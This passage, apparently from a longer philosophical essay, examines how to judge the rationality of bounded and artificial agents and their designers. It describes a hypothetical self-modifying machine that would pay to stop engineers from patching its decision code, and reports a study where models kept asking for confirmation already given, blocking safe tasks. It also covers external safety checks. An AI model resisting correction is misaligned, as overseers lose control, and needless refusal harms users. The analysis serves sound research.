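If behaviour is the only evidence, and nothing restricts the goals and limits we may propose, we can excuse any failure by proposing that the agent wanted to do exactly what she did, or that she could have done nothing else. Bounded optimality has the same loophole, because every agent is boundedly optimal if its machine can run only the program it is running. We can just as easily call any success a failure by assuming the perverse planner.

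To prevent this, we have to establish the goal or the limit independently of the failure. For example, if we take the courier's goal from his delivery order, which has the parcel due by noon, we can't later say that he wanted to be late. We could also test his limit by timing him with the tide tables on a quiet afternoon. If he needs an hour for the calculation, he couldn't have finished it on the road. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the test is only more behaviour, so it supports the excuse only if we assume that he was trying both times. That assumption seems very safe, and it is much weaker than assuming that he is rational in general.

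Evidence about how an agent reaches a decision can distinguish between goals that fit the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand he could have would beat hers, but he has been playing so confidently that he may well hold it. She stays in the game. She may be relying on the odds to win his money, or relying on his confidence as a sign that she will lose, which would flatter him. These goals are opposites in this hand, but her action fits both. Suppose we can see how she decides. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in when it is below one half, she wants to lose.

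This works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest. A brain lacks the labels that programmers may have given a computer's variables, and Aronowitz's two models show that people can agree on the whole mechanism and still disagree about which part is the preference. Evidence from inside an agent can therefore rule out many excuses, but only when combined with a view of what would count as a goal inside that agent.

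The trader's soup is an easier case because anyone can measure her ladle. If it holds 300 ml and she never fills it, its size doesn't explain the shortfall. If it holds 280 ml, it does, and we would have to find out whether she knew its size when she bought it.

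## Choosing a standard for an artificial agent

The trader has an excuse for her short bowls if her ladle was too small and she could not have known it. A soup machine that pours 280 ml can be excused in the same way, but someone chose the size of its ladle. The people who build an agent decide its goals, its expectations and how long it can calculate. So a limit the agent cannot escape may be one its maker could have removed.

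### What the maker has to settle

Suppose a company builds a robot to do the courier's job. The robot's goal has to weigh late parcels against broken ones, so "deliver by noon" is not enough. On its first morning in a new town, the robot needs a probability that the bridge is open. It also needs a rule for choosing between a route that is usually fast and one that is never very slow. If a thousand robots run the same software, the rule must also specify whether each robot treats the others' choices as fixed. Finally, the company has to buy a processor and set a time limit for each decision.

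Philosophers can leave these questions open, but a working program has to use some prior and some decision procedure. If nobody thinks about the prior, the route planner may treat every road as open until it receives a closure report, which amounts to assigning probability 1 to the bridge being open. A robot that takes the first route on its list also has a decision procedure, though perhaps not one that anyone intended.

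### Rational for whom?

*Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* argues that once agents have limited computing resources, rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. On this view, calling a robot rational is a comment on how well it suits its designer's purposes and knowledge.

We can test the idea by giving the robot the human courier's problem. The robot has the tide tables and the lifting schedule, but its processor needs 40 minutes to work out whether the bridge will be closed, and the trip takes only 20 minutes. The robot takes the bridge, which gets it there on time with probability 0.9, but this morning it arrives late. The failure was unavoidable for the robot, since no program on that processor could have finished the calculation in time.

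For £30, the company could have fitted a faster processor that let the robot know about closures in advance, raising its chance of arriving on time to 0.97, as reading the notice did for the courier. If a late parcel costs the company £5, the faster processor saves an average of 0.07 × £5, or 35p, a trip and pays for itself after 86 trips. A company that knew about the bridge and expected 1,000 trips gave up £350 to save £30, so this morning's lateness was partly its own avoidable failure. A company that expected only 50 trips was right to buy the slower processor, because the faster one would have saved it only £17.50. The robot is the same in both cases and is late for the same reason, so we can't tell whether the company chose well by assessing the robot alone.

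The paper draws consequences for four subjects: the assessment of rationality, induction, reactivity and metalevel control. We can use the robot to illustrate what these might be. We would assess it against the other robots the company could have built. Its prior would be the company's bet about where it will work. A reflex that stops the wheels when something runs into the road could be perfectly rational, even though the robot does no reasoning before it brakes. The company would decide how long the robot should deliberate, either by fixing a time limit or by writing a program to set one.

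This view is close to Russell's bounded optimality. It also lets us apply Gilboa's test to machines even though they can't be embarrassed, because an analysis of the robot's choices can embarrass its designer.

The view does not supply an absolute standard, because the designer still needs ends and a prior, and two designers can differ in theirs, as the trader and her neighbour did. It also assumes we know who the designer is. A robot that throws parcels over garden fences may suit a manufacturer whose customers pay for speed, but not the people who receive the parcels. If the manufacturer, the delivery firm and the recipient want different things, the robot can be rational relative to one party's ends and irrational relative to another's.

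### A criterion and a procedure

The designer also has to choose a decision theory. Garfinkel uses separate labels for causal decision theory as a criterion and as a procedure. The criterion, *R_CDT*, is the claim that a decision is rational only if the agent can expect it to cause the best results. The procedure, *P_CDT*, is to always take the action that is rational under R_CDT. Philosophers who defend causal decision theory usually mean the criterion, while people who write about artificial agents often mean the procedure.

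Someone can accept R_CDT and still refuse to build a machine that runs P_CDT. Building a machine is an action, so by R_CDT the rational choice is to build whichever machine will cause the best results. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case in which that machine does not follow P_CDT. A rich trading program faces a blackmailer who has read its source code and can predict what it will do. He has written a virus that will cost the program and himself at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he predicts that the program will pay.

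Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a program that runs P_CDT pays. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, but would not release it if the program would refuse. Before anyone has read the code, the choice of program affects what the blackmailer will do, so even under R_CDT, the best choice is to build a program that refuses.

The blackmailer need not be a perfect predictor. Suppose he is right 90% of the time about either kind of program:

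| Program | Chance that he releases the virus | Loss if he does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0.9 | $100 million | $90 million |
| Refuses | 0.1 | $150 million | $15 million |

With these sums, the program that refuses is the better one to build whenever he is right more than 60% of the time.

Parfit discussed a human version, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe, and the man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though he acts irrationally under its influence. In the same way, a causal theorist can say that the company was right to build the program that refuses, but that the program acts irrationally in the rare case where the blackmailer misjudges it and its refusal costs an extra $50 million. On the designer-relative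 view, the program has done nothing irrational, and the loss is the company's bad luck.

A supporter of functional decision theory would build the same program, for other reasons. Designers therefore seem able to ignore the dispute between the theories when the choice of machine comes before the prediction and influences it. But the designer's criterion matters if the blackmailer made up his mind last year, after studying the company's engineers and predicting what they would build. An engineer who accepts R_CDT then has no causal reason to build the program that refuses, while a functional decision theorist still has her usual reason. Cases like this are probably rare.

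### The case for an idealised theory

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. They think that designers need more than a procedure that has worked so far. In their example, from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm would have evolved one in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks of a circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers, a possibility that no test in the simulation would have revealed.

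Soares and Fallenstein conclude that when a system faces situations nobody has imagined, confidence in it has to come from understanding why its procedure should choose well. They therefore want an exact definition of the best decision, as a process that takes a description of any environment and an agent in it, and finds the agent's best available action. No computer could run this process, but it would specify what practical methods are supposed to approximate.

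An obvious objection is that a clever enough machine could improve its own decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein reply that it would improve the procedure only by the standard it already had. Suppose a machine that runs P_CDT will soon face an exact copy of itself in this game:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Machine defects | 3 | 1 |

Before the copying, the machine can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so the machine will get 2 instead of 1, and P_CDT recommends the rewrite. After the copying, the machine can no longer affect its twin. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the twin does, so P_CDT now recommends leaving the program alone, and both machines end up with 1. The machine had the same preferences throughout, but it changed how it worked out what would happen if it acted differently. Soares and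 Fallenstein call the preferences and this kind of reasoning together an *optimization target*, and argue that designers have to get both parts right.

A self-modifying P_CDT machine would therefore protect itself only against predictors who read its code after the change. If a blackmailer already has the original code, the machine treats his prediction as a fact it cannot influence. It might pay up to $49 million to stop engineers from patching it to refuse blackmail, because it expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. The machine would consider the loss to the blackmailer unavoidable, but the engineers could have avoided it by writing different code at the start, so they have a strong reason not to leave the choice of decision theory to the machine.

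Soares and Fallenstein favour *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of functional decision theory. It chooses a whole policy in advance and treats every copy of the agent's algorithm as making the same choice. They also acknowledge its faults. In one game, a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. The person knows that the agent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and she gets $9. One formal version of the theory can also fail on a trivial program that always picks the worst of three options. This version can prove that the program never picks the middle option. Because anything follows from a falsehood, it can then also prove that picking the middle option would have the best result.

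They suggest that if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time, the machine could work out which theory people would have chosen after longer thought, but that designers would first have to trust it to make that judgement.

Soares and Fallenstein argue convincingly against relying on tests alone, but their case for a single ideal is weaker, because the "best available action" also depends on an assumption about what would change if the machine chose differently. In the game against a copy, they let the copy's choice vary with the machine's, whereas a causal theorist holds it fixed, like the prediction in Newcomb's problem. An exact definition would tell designers what they were approximating, but they would first have to decide that it was the right definition.

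### What AI researchers mean by "rational"

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no unified definition of rationality, although AI textbooks are full of rational agents. Researchers disagree about whether machines should reason correctly or act successfully, and whether the model should be people or an ideal. Even Russell's list of four notions varies between summaries. The survey includes Simon's satisficing where Russell's 1997 paper has metalevel rationality.

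Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think bounded optimality is arguably the best framework, though hard to achieve. To sort kinds of irrationality, however, they use perfect rationality as the benchmark. They then describe four departures from it that can produce the best results:

| Departure | When it can be best |
|---|---|
| Settling for a good enough option | Time or computing power is short |
| Acting at random | The agent is still learning, or an opponent could exploit a fixed pattern |
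| Passing up the most profitable action | Opponents are hostile or irrational |
| Copying human biases | The agent works with people |

Several of these count as irrational only because the benchmark evaluates one action at a time. Suppose the robot's usual route takes 40 minutes, and a new one takes either 30 minutes every time or 60 minutes every time, with equal probability. Trying the new route takes 5 minutes longer on average, so it looks irrational if today's trip is judged by itself. But there is a 50% chance that it will save 10 minutes on every later trip, an average saving of 5 minutes per trip. If at least two trips remain after today's, trying the new route has the higher expected value.

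*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) argues that when AI researchers call a machine rational, the norm they apply rests on a description of how people do reason. When we call a person irrational, by contrast, we compare her with how people ought to reason. One reason AI relies on such a description is that humans are the only commonly acknowledged example of rational beings. Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, established the comparison with humans early in the field. Another reason is that people fear machines whose behaviour they cannot predict, and find it easier to work with ones that reason in familiar ways.

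This fits research on conversation and teamwork much better than it fits AIXI, which Hutter defined without reference to human psychology. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* itself mentions AIXI and statistical translation as exceptions. But it identifies a tradeoff designers face between accuracy and familiarity. People make systematic errors, so a machine that reasons like a person will make some of them too, and a machine that avoids them may be harder for people to understand.

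### Standards that nobody chose

A large language model's habits of choice come from training, not from a decision procedure that its makers wrote line by line. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and further training then pushes its answers towards ones that people find helpful and safe. This process also produces habits that nobody considered.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that we tend to judge language models by the wrong standard. A model that looks irrational because it contradicts itself may be doing what it was trained to do, since its training rewarded likely text rather than consistent text. They describe the problem as mismatched objectives, not faulty reasoning.

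That is a useful warning, but it goes too far as an excuse. It assumes that the training objective is the model's goal, and by the same reasoning almost any behaviour would count as success at something. Models also predict text imperfectly, so they fall short of that goal as well. And a company that sells a model as a legal adviser has chosen a standard for it, whatever the training rewarded. If the model invents a precedent, the company could have tested for that mismatch between training and use.

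Decision theory is a clear example of a standard that training sets by default. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and others published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some of the questions test whether a model can do the reasoning, and have answers that every decision theorist accepts, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others ask about choices on which theorists disagree, which shows which way a model leans. The researchers found that models from different companies leaned in different directions. Models that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second, and their leanings were consistent across different types of question.

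The correlation does not prove that evidential decision theory is correct, because more capable models may have absorbed more of the writing that favours taking one box. An answer to a question about boxes is also weaker evidence than a choice with something at stake. But the consistency suggests that the models had picked up something like a decision theory. This could matter in practice, because copies of one model may have to deal with each other, like the machine and its twin.

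### Judging an agent by what it had

Some recent proposals set aside the choice of theory and address how to assess agents already in use. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that new AI agents make up their plans as they go, so engineers can't inspect those plans in advance as they can a fixed set of rules. Drawing on Simon, Foster proposes that we judge each decision by the knowledge, time and means the agent had when making it. By this standard, an agent can behave correctly and still fail to achieve its goal.

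This is the negative definition of rationality in an engineer's terms, and it too leaves unclear what counts as an option. An agent that never looks anything up will always know very little, so its ignorance could always excuse it. Foster partly deals with this by making the agent manage its own limits, deciding how much computation, money, risk and human attention each decision warrants. The robot is therefore responsible for not reading the closure notice, though whoever set its budget is responsible for the budget's size.

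Foster also lists more exact measures, but these can disagree, so somebody has to decide which one to put in the contract. Suppose the robot keeps taking the bridge and arrives on time on 90% of its trips. Its decisions were reasonable given what it knew, and it meets a "good enough" threshold of, say, 85%. But Foster defines regret by comparison with a policy that has full information. Such a policy would be on time on 97% of trips, so the robot falls short by 7 percentage points, although it never made a choice that it could have recognised as worse.

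Foster would not rely on the agent's judgement to prevent the worst outcomes. He defines a *safety envelope* as a set of states that the agent must never leave. Because nobody can check every plan that an open-ended agent might produce, he suggests enforcing this limit with a small, separate mechanism that blocks unsafe actions whatever the agent proposes. A barrier that keeps the robot off a raised bridge works even if the robot's decision theory is terrible. Soares and Fallenstein want to know why a system will choose well, whereas Foster's barrier protects against its bad choices. However, the barrier can stop only the dangers that its designers listed, so it does not answer Soares and Fallenstein's worry about situations nobody has imagined.

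Reasonable decisions can also add up to a bad result. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the agent makes a sensible choice with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, no single decision was unreasonable, but whoever let the agent run for ten steps without a check could have calculated the risk beforehand.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one agent hands part of its task to another. Foster thinks that an agent should pass on only some of its own permissions and budget, and that whoever delegated the work should be accountable for it. He treats the exact rules for this as an open problem and leaves the wider questions of governance to others.

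### Stopping before an action that cannot be undone

An agent can sometimes turn an unavoidable failure into an avoidable one by asking a question. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they reward an agent only for finishing its task, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful check. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

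Suppose an agent has to delete one of two customer records and has a 70% chance of guessing the right one. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing has an expected score of 0.7, and asking scores 0 if it uses up the time allowed. If deleting the wrong record scores −10 instead, the expected score for guessing falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3. An agent that asks and then deletes the right record scores 0.9, after a 0.1 penalty for asking. The agent has the same information in both cases, so the scoring rule determines whether guessing is rational. An agent trained on the first rule may keep guessing in a job where the second one applies.

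Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, in which an agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a step to obtain it. They distinguish three gaps:

- The agent lacks a required detail. Someone tells it to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. It should ask for exactly those details.
- It cannot confirm the state of things, for example because a web page may be out of date. It should make one limited check, and hand over to a person if that does not settle the matter.
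- It lacks permission for a binding or high-impact step. It should describe the step and ask for approval.

The organisation that deploys the agent decides which steps need approval, because a model can misjudge which steps are sensitive or be persuaded to treat a sensitive step as routine. For the same reason, separate software intercepts the agent's actions and runs the checks.

They tried this on seven language models with 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of the tasks something was missing, so the agent should have paused. In the other 24 it had everything it needed. Each model worked without a policy, with written instructions to be careful, and with the separate checks. The results for four of them show how much the models differed:

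| Model | Measure | No policy | Written instructions | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hazardous tasks stopped | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| | Safe tasks completed | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazardous tasks stopped | 51% | 63% | 88% |
| | Safe tasks completed | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hazardous tasks stopped | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| | Safe tasks completed | 29% | 8% | 79% |
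| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hazardous tasks stopped | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| | Safe tasks completed | 46% | 63% | 92% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The separate checks stopped more hazardous actions than the instructions did for all seven models. Six of the models also completed more safe tasks with the checks than with the instructions, while Llama completed two fewer.

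The results are encouraging, but the study was small, and each safe task accounts for about 4 percentage points. A language model generated the 144 tasks from 24 that people had written. The tasks contained only the three gaps that the checks test for, so the study could not show how well the checks would work on a fourth.

The proposal assumes that an agent can recognise a gap before it acts and that pausing is safe. When both are true, going ahead is an avoidable failure, like driving off without reading the notice. But stopping on a level crossing to ask for directions is a bad choice for a robot, and a robot that carries insulin may do harm by waiting. Foster's version is more flexible because he asks for stronger justification before irreversible actions but does not require a pause. Neither approach removes the problem of traps, because an agent can lock a door behind it without any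 sign that the step is irreversible.

Each pause also leaves a record of what was missing, what the agent did about it and what happened next. This record helps in judging excuses because the separate software makes it before anyone knows the result, so its evidence of the agent's limits does not depend on the failure it might excuse.

A manager who reads a clear description of a payment and approves it takes on part of the responsibility for the decision. If the agents send her 400 requests a day and she has time to read 50, her approval of the other 350 is little evidence that anyone judged them safe. Foster therefore treats human attention as a scarce resource that a system has to allocate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to a similar burden on the organisation, which has to write a rule for every tool its agents can use. A small team can do that for a fixed set of payroll operations,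 but hundreds of different tools require experts in each area and someone with the authority to decide which mistakes the organisation will risk.
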